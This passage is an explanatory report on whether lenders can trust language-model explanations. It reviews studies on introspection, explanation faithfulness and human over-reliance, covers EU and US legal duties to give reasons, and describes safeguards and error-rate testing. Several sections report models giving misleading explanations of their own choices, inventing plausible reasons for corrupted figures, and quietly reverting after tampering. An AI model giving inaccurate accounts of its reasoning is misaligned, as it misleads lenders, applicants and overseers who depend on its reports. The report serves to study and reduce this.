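Such access is also unreliable. When Lindsey added a pattern in another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified it only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions, though it reported no patterns in 100 trials without one.

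In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found a similar rate for whole answers. When they inserted answers that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model detected the tampering in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models often went back to their usual answer without mentioning the tampering, so a lender who sees a model change its answer may not learn why.

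### How much stated reasons reveal

The best evidence that explanations carry real information comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which five models predicted how each of 18 models would answer a slightly altered question. The researchers measured how much the explanations helped as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

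For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% provides 30% of the possible improvement (6 of 20 percentage points). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanation therefore seems to contain information about that model that other models lack.

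However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so badly misleading that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

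One of the tasks used the same 1994 census data as Kaur and colleagues' study. In that task, explanations were more often misleading when the new question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex or race. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant inputs, rather than mainly hiding social biases.

Larger models may explain themselves better, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own prediction, and found a strong correlation (0.87) between model size and success. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations improved with size among the open Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models.

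Training may help too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes adding one word to a prompt and checking whether the explanation reflects that word's effect. If a model calls someone generous for staying late to finish a colleague's report, but changes its judgement when the word "secretly" is added, its new explanation should mention the secrecy.

However, a model that explains its mistakes frankly may still have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and later explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but its judgements were also the most biased. The researchers take this as evidence that such explanations are plausible text, not reports of how the model reached its judgement.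 But if a model relies on stereotypes and says so, its explanation is correct, at least in general terms.

### Predicting, rationalising and explaining

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that people often treat three different achievements as one. Wang discusses models that explain human decisions, but the distinction also applies to models that explain their own.

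| Achievement | Evidence it needs | Example with loans |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a decision | Correct predictions in new cases | The stated reason helps a lender guess whom the model will refuse. |
| Giving a rationale | Readers find the account coherent and plausible | A loan officer agrees that heavy debt is a good reason to refuse. |
| Explaining a decision | Tests that separate the real cause from other plausible ones | Lowering the debt changes the refusal, and changing other likely causes does not. |

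By this standard, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mainly shows that explanations help with prediction. Freedman and Toni's regression is also predictive, but their evidence about causes comes from removing attributes and checking whether the choice changed.

A stated reason can predict a model's decisions well even if it didn't drive them. Suppose a model refuses loans to everyone from one district, where most people have heavy debts. If the model gives debt as its reason, a lender could use that reason to predict most of the refusals. The predictions would be wrong only for people in the district without heavy debts and for heavily indebted people elsewhere. These cases may be a small part of the lender's files, but the lender needs them to tell whether debt or the district drove the decisions.

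## When can a decision maker rely on a model's explanation?

A lender usually sees one recommendation and one explanation, but not the reruns that could show what influenced the model. How useful the explanation is then depends largely on how people respond to explanations, and whether they respond differently when the answer is wrong.

### How explanations affect readers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight hard general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from an AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Kim and colleagues had prepared the responses using ChatGPT and another AI service. Some responses included a paragraph of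 explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants probably agreed with wrong answers so often, even without an explanation, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

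Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, and people could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw an explanation. In the loan example, the follow-up might be a request for a payslip.

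Even so, explanations raised people's average accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because agreement rose by 11 percentage points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 63% to 72%. Explanations could therefore improve a lender's decisions on average while making staff more likely to accept the few wrong recommendations.

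Sources did more to reduce agreement with wrong answers, lowering it from 78% to 68%. But agreement was 77% when an explanation accompanied the sources. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of everything a model cites.

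Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory explanations and 83% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest drawing readers' attention to contradictions. That may help, but the contradictions occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference in agreement. Pointing out contradictions would not help with a story about a bonus, because the story is consistent with an income of 48,000.

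An experienced loan officer knows more about incomes than these participants knew about South America, and so might be harder to mislead. But the officer may also have a hundred files to read that day, which would leave little time to check each explanation.

### Turning scores into stories

A lender may also use a language model to explain the decisions of another system. A conventional machine-learning model assesses the applicant, SHAP scores the influence of each input, and the language model turns those scores into a short narrative.

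*How good is my story?* gave language models a table of the four most influential inputs for each case. Each row contained the input's SHAP score, its value for that case, its average value and a description. The prompt was to give the importance and direction of each effect in about ten sentences, and to suggest briefly why each input might have had that effect.

This last request requires the model to supply reasons that are not in the table. The result is often harmless. In a football example, the narrative included the explanation that two goals improved a team's chance of winning an award because scoring is a key part of performance. But if a loan file listed an applicant's income with an extra zero, the same prompt could produce sound reasoning about the wrong figure, such as that the high income favoured approval because high earners can absorb unexpected costs.

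There is still a good case for narratives. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which 20 users generally preferred narratives to SHAP charts, finding them easier to understand and more informative. The charts are not a safe alternative, since data scientists accepted the false spike at age 38 while looking at one. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing people how a model weighted its inputs made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

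Narratives can also be accurate. With ordinary tables and detailed instructions, four language models from 2024 described the direction of an effect correctly at least 96% of the time, about as often as the researchers did when they wrote narratives by hand. Because the table includes averages, a narrative can also compare the applicant's income of 48,000 with the average of 4,800, which may be more useful to a lender than the SHAP score.

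When the researchers reversed the scores, the narratives still described 15% to 31% of the effects, depending on the model, in their sensible direction. The researchers also tried to detect strange reasons automatically by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 reasons that people had deliberately made to sound unreasonable, but it did not reliably detect strange reasons in narratives about the reversed scores. For two of the four models, the reasons in those narratives had lower perplexity than reasons written from the correct tables. The researchers suggest that the models favoured plausible text, which would defeat any check that looks for implausible text.

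Suh and colleagues also describe a loan-approval experiment with 306 people. Some asked a chat assistant based on a language model about the system's predictions, while others used a dashboard or a simpler rule-based assistant. The language model's fluent answers increased engagement and trust, but people also trusted the system when its predictions were wrong. The experiment does not show whether people would have noticed an incorrect income figure.

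Karolczak and Stefanowski propose showing people typical cases alongside the one they are judging. They argue that people find it easier to compare things with familiar examples than to weigh a list of numbers. A lender who saw the 48,000 next to three typical applicants earning about 4,800 would have a good chance of noticing the discrepancy. The idea is sensible, but they support it with research on how people think, not a test on faulty records.

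### When a lender owes an applicant a reason

An explanation matters most to people whose applications fail, and the law may give them a right to one. The EU's AI Act gives this right to people significantly affected by decisions that rely on "high-risk" AI systems. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

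It is unclear whether this right already applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, written before the EU amended the Act in July 2026, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the amendment left that general date unchanged. But the amendment, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying credit systems as high-risk. It does not postpone the chapter that contains the right to an explanation, so the right seems to have taken effect before the classification it depends on.

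The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the December 2027 date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that applicants have no right to an explanation under the Act before that date, and that those assessed by an older system may not have one after it either. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for reasons. Under the official guidance on Regulation B, which implements the Act, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. This is close to requiring a faithful explanation. A model's stated reasons often differ from what drove its decision, so a lender who copies them into the refusal letter risks violating this requirement.

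Neither law clearly requires the underlying record to be correct. Suppose an applicant earns 4,800 a month, but a missing digit turns this into 480 and the lender refuses the loan. A letter that gives insufficient income as the reason would probably satisfy both laws, because the lender did refuse the loan for that reason. If the model suggested that the applicant works part-time and the letter repeated this, the letter would be less likely to satisfy them. Either the part-time job did not affect the decision and the letter is inaccurate, or the lender refused the loan because of something the model invented.

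An accurate explanation can help the applicant find the error if it is specific enough. An applicant who reads that the lender refused the loan because of "a recorded income of 480 a month" can correct the mistake with a payslip, but one who reads only "insufficient income" may assume the lender has strict standards. Quoting the figure is therefore good practice even where the law does not require it.

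These duties offer little protection against the extra zero in the 48,000, because the error leads to an approval. Applicants rarely ask why they got a loan, and this one may notice only when the repayments are too high.

### Checking records before the model sees them

The simplest safeguard is to run automatic checks on a file before giving it to the model, like the checks US mortgage lenders must run before filing. If a rule had rejected any day with more than 24 hours of sleep, GPT-5-nano would never have had to explain the student who apparently slept for 25.67 hours. Rules give the same result every time, however plausible the story behind an anomaly. They can also match a language model at finding well-defined faults, as a conventional script did in the audit of clinical prediction models.

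To catch the 48,000 income, a rule would have to compare it with the incomes of similar applicants. At the error rates in the earlier illustration, such a rule would send only one file in 400 to staff, and four out of five of those files would contain an error. Staff should see these files before the model does, because the model's explanation of the income may give them a reason to accept the figure.

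Rules catch only the faults that someone thought of in advance. A rule can compare an age with a date of birth, but noticing that a street is in the wrong city takes more knowledge.

If a faulty file does reach the model, the model needs a way to report the problem. A lender can easily add "this record may contain an error" to the possible answers. A similar option helped Zhang and Li's agents much more with missing evidence than with reversed evidence, and instructions to use only the listed evidence reduced overreach without eliminating it. These measures help a model report a possible error it has detected, but it may never detect an error in an income that looks normal.

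### Making the model fill in a form

The World Bank compares its method for explaining odd statistics to filling in a form rather than writing an essay. It considered asking models for two or three sentences on each anomaly, but found that such text was hard to compare and often lacked evidence. It also considered a table of known events that software could match to odd values by country and year. The table would be precise for the events it listed but useless for new ones.

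The World Bank's *Elicitation Pipeline* sets out the form. After a statistical program flags an odd value, the model chooses a cause from the fixed list mentioned earlier, which also includes a fault in the flagging program. It then gives its confidence, cites specific evidence, and rates that evidence for strength and ease of verification. The table shows the World Bank's example, in which Nigeria's GDP growth fell from 6.3% in 2014 to −1.6% in 2016, and how the same rules might apply to the loan file.

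| Field | Nigeria's GDP growth | An income of 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Outside event | Insufficient data |
| Confidence | 0.92 | 0.5 or less |
| Evidence | The fall in oil prices and the 2016 recession | None in the file |
| Strength of evidence | Strong and direct | No evidence |
| Verifiability | Well documented | Not applicable |

Only strong, direct evidence counts as confirming a cause. The instructions also tell the model to prefer "insufficient data" over "creative inference" when it is unsure, and forbid citations as vague as "international organization". If several models fill in the form and disagree, another model chooses between their answers. In one example, GPT-4o attributed an anomaly to an outside event and Gemini 2.0 Flash attributed it to a change in measurement, and the judging model chose GPT-4o's answer. A person then approves or rejects the result.

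In its *Anomaly Explanation Methodology Handbook* (2025), the World Bank expects the strict format to reduce invented content and after-the-fact rationalisation. It reports that, without the cautious instructions, models tended to write confident stories that nobody could verify. This experience is useful, but the handbook gives no figures for how often the completed forms are right. It warns that models may still invent plausible events, and treats each explanation as a hypothesis for a person to check.

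The form probably helps most by making this check easier. A reviewer can look up a named recession in a minute. The ratings are less useful, because the model rates its own evidence and can describe an invented event as well documented. Even a real event does not rule out a data error. The 2016 recession makes a fall in Nigeria's growth believable, but someone could still have mistyped that year's figure.

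The form also makes it harder to argue for an error than for an event. When the model chooses "data error", the evidence fields stay empty, so it can support that choice only in the written explanation. But a record can contain evidence of an error. For example, an income exactly ten times what the applicant reported last year is a good reason to suspect an extra zero. A lender who adopts the form should add a field for such evidence, and another for the document that would show whether the value is an error.

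### A second model that argues back

Suh and colleagues propose using a language model as a devil's advocate that challenges an explanation instead of making it easier to read. They offer seven types of prompt, including ones for pointing out uncertainty, comparing two explanations that disagree, and finding a small change to the input that would reverse the decision.

Suh and colleagues did not test the prompts and say that others should. They cite an earlier experiment in which groups used a language model as a devil's advocate while deciding whether to follow an AI system's recommendations, and found it useful. They also cite research on designs that make people think before accepting an AI system's answer. These designs helped people reject wrong answers, but people liked the most effective ones least. A loan officer who finds the objections tiresome may stop reading them.

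For faulty records, the bigger problem is that none of the seven prompts covers whether the data are correct. They focus on the predictive model, the explanation tool or the user. One tells the model to ask users who disagree with a prediction whether they have overlooked something. A lender who doubted the 48,000 might respond by imagining a bonus to explain it. A better prompt for catching such errors would tell the second model to argue that the figure is wrong, name the most likely mistake, and suggest how to check.

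That prompt has its own weakness, because it assumes there is something to argue against. If a model can find an objection to any file, its objection to this one gives the lender no information. The lender also should not let the two models settle the matter between themselves, since many models drop a correct answer as soon as someone disagrees. The objections are best used as suggestions for what to check, and only if the model raises them more often for faulty files than for sound ones.

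### Testing a model with corrupted copies

A lender can test how reliable a model's warnings are on real files. The lender takes 200 past applications that staff have verified against payslips and other documents. Staff then copy each file and put one realistic error in the copy, such as an extra zero, a missing digit or two swapped values. The model assesses each of the 400 files in a separate session, with the prompt staff normally use. Adding a request to look for errors would make the model appear to catch more of them than it does in normal use.

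Someone who does not know which files are corrupted then sorts the responses by whether the model flagged a value, did not mention it, or gave a reason why it makes sense. On a corrupted file, a flag counts only if it identifies the value that staff changed.

Suppose the model flags 120 of the corrupted files (60%) and 10 of the clean ones (5%). Half of the test files contain an error, but errors are much rarer in ordinary work. If 2% of real records are wrong, then 10,000 records include 200 wrong ones and 9,800 correct ones. The model flags 120 of the wrong records and 490 of the correct ones, so the chance that a flagged record is wrong is

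120 / (120 + 490) ≈ 20%.

It leaves 80 wrong records and 9,310 correct ones unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged record is wrong is

80 / (80 + 9,310) ≈ 0.9%.

About four in five flags are false alarms, but flags are still worth following up because a flagged record is ten times as likely to be wrong as the average record. An unflagged record is a little less than half as likely to be wrong as the average.

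The 5% false alarm rate was measured on only 200 clean files, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%. The chance that a flagged record is wrong would be 31% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one, while the chance that an unflagged record is wrong would hardly change. The lender also needs to know how common errors are. Checking 500 random files against documents would turn up about 10 errors if the error rate were 2%, which is enough for a rough estimate.

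The lender can use the same 400 files to test the other safeguards. Suppose a devil's advocate reviews the unflagged records and objects to half of the wrong ones and 30% of the correct ones. In 10,000 records, it would find 40 more errors but raise about 2,800 more false alarms, or 70 for each error. Few lenders would think this worthwhile. The lender should also repeat the test after changing the prompt or the model, since a newer model can be worse at this, as GPT-5.2 was with missing images.

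### What a reassuring explanation is worth

Suppose the model writes a reassuring explanation for every file it does not flag. It would then reassure the lender about 40% of the corrupted files and 95% of the clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the value of that reassurance:

odds of an error after reassurance = odds before × 40/95.

Reassurance always multiplies the odds by about 0.42, but the resulting probability depends on how suspicious the file was to begin with.

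| Chance of error before asking the model | After a flag | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 63% |

The last row applies to the income of 48,000, which had about an 80% chance of being wrong before the explanation and is still more likely to be wrong than right after a reassuring one. A more detailed or better-written explanation would not change this, unless the test showed that the model writes such explanations less often for corrupted files.

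The chance of error after reassurance may be even higher than 63%. The 5% rate of false alarms comes from mostly ordinary files, and a model would probably flag a genuine income of 48,000 more often than that. If it flagged half of such genuine incomes, it would reassure the lender on the other half and on 40% of the errors, and that chance would rise to 76%. The test should therefore include records that are unusual but correct, such as high incomes confirmed by payslips.

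An explanation for a specific value could even be a warning sign. Ordinary values need no explaining, so suppose the model explains why a value makes sense in 25% of the corrupted files but only 10% of the clean ones. A file with such an explanation would then have about a 5% chance of error, up from 2%. None of the studies described so far measured these two rates, but the lender can get them from the same test by counting explanations separately from responses that don't mention the value.

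Whether the lender can rely on the explanation then depends on what a mistake would cost. A check is worth making when the chance of error exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it would prevent. If obtaining a payslip costs 20 and acting on a wrong record costs 1,000 on average, the threshold is 2%. The lender can accept an ordinary unflagged file, which has a 0.9% chance of error, but should ask for a payslip if the model flags the file. It should also ask the applicant with the 48,000 for one, whatever the model has written. If a wrong record would cost 5,000 instead, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the lender should ask every applicant for a payslip.
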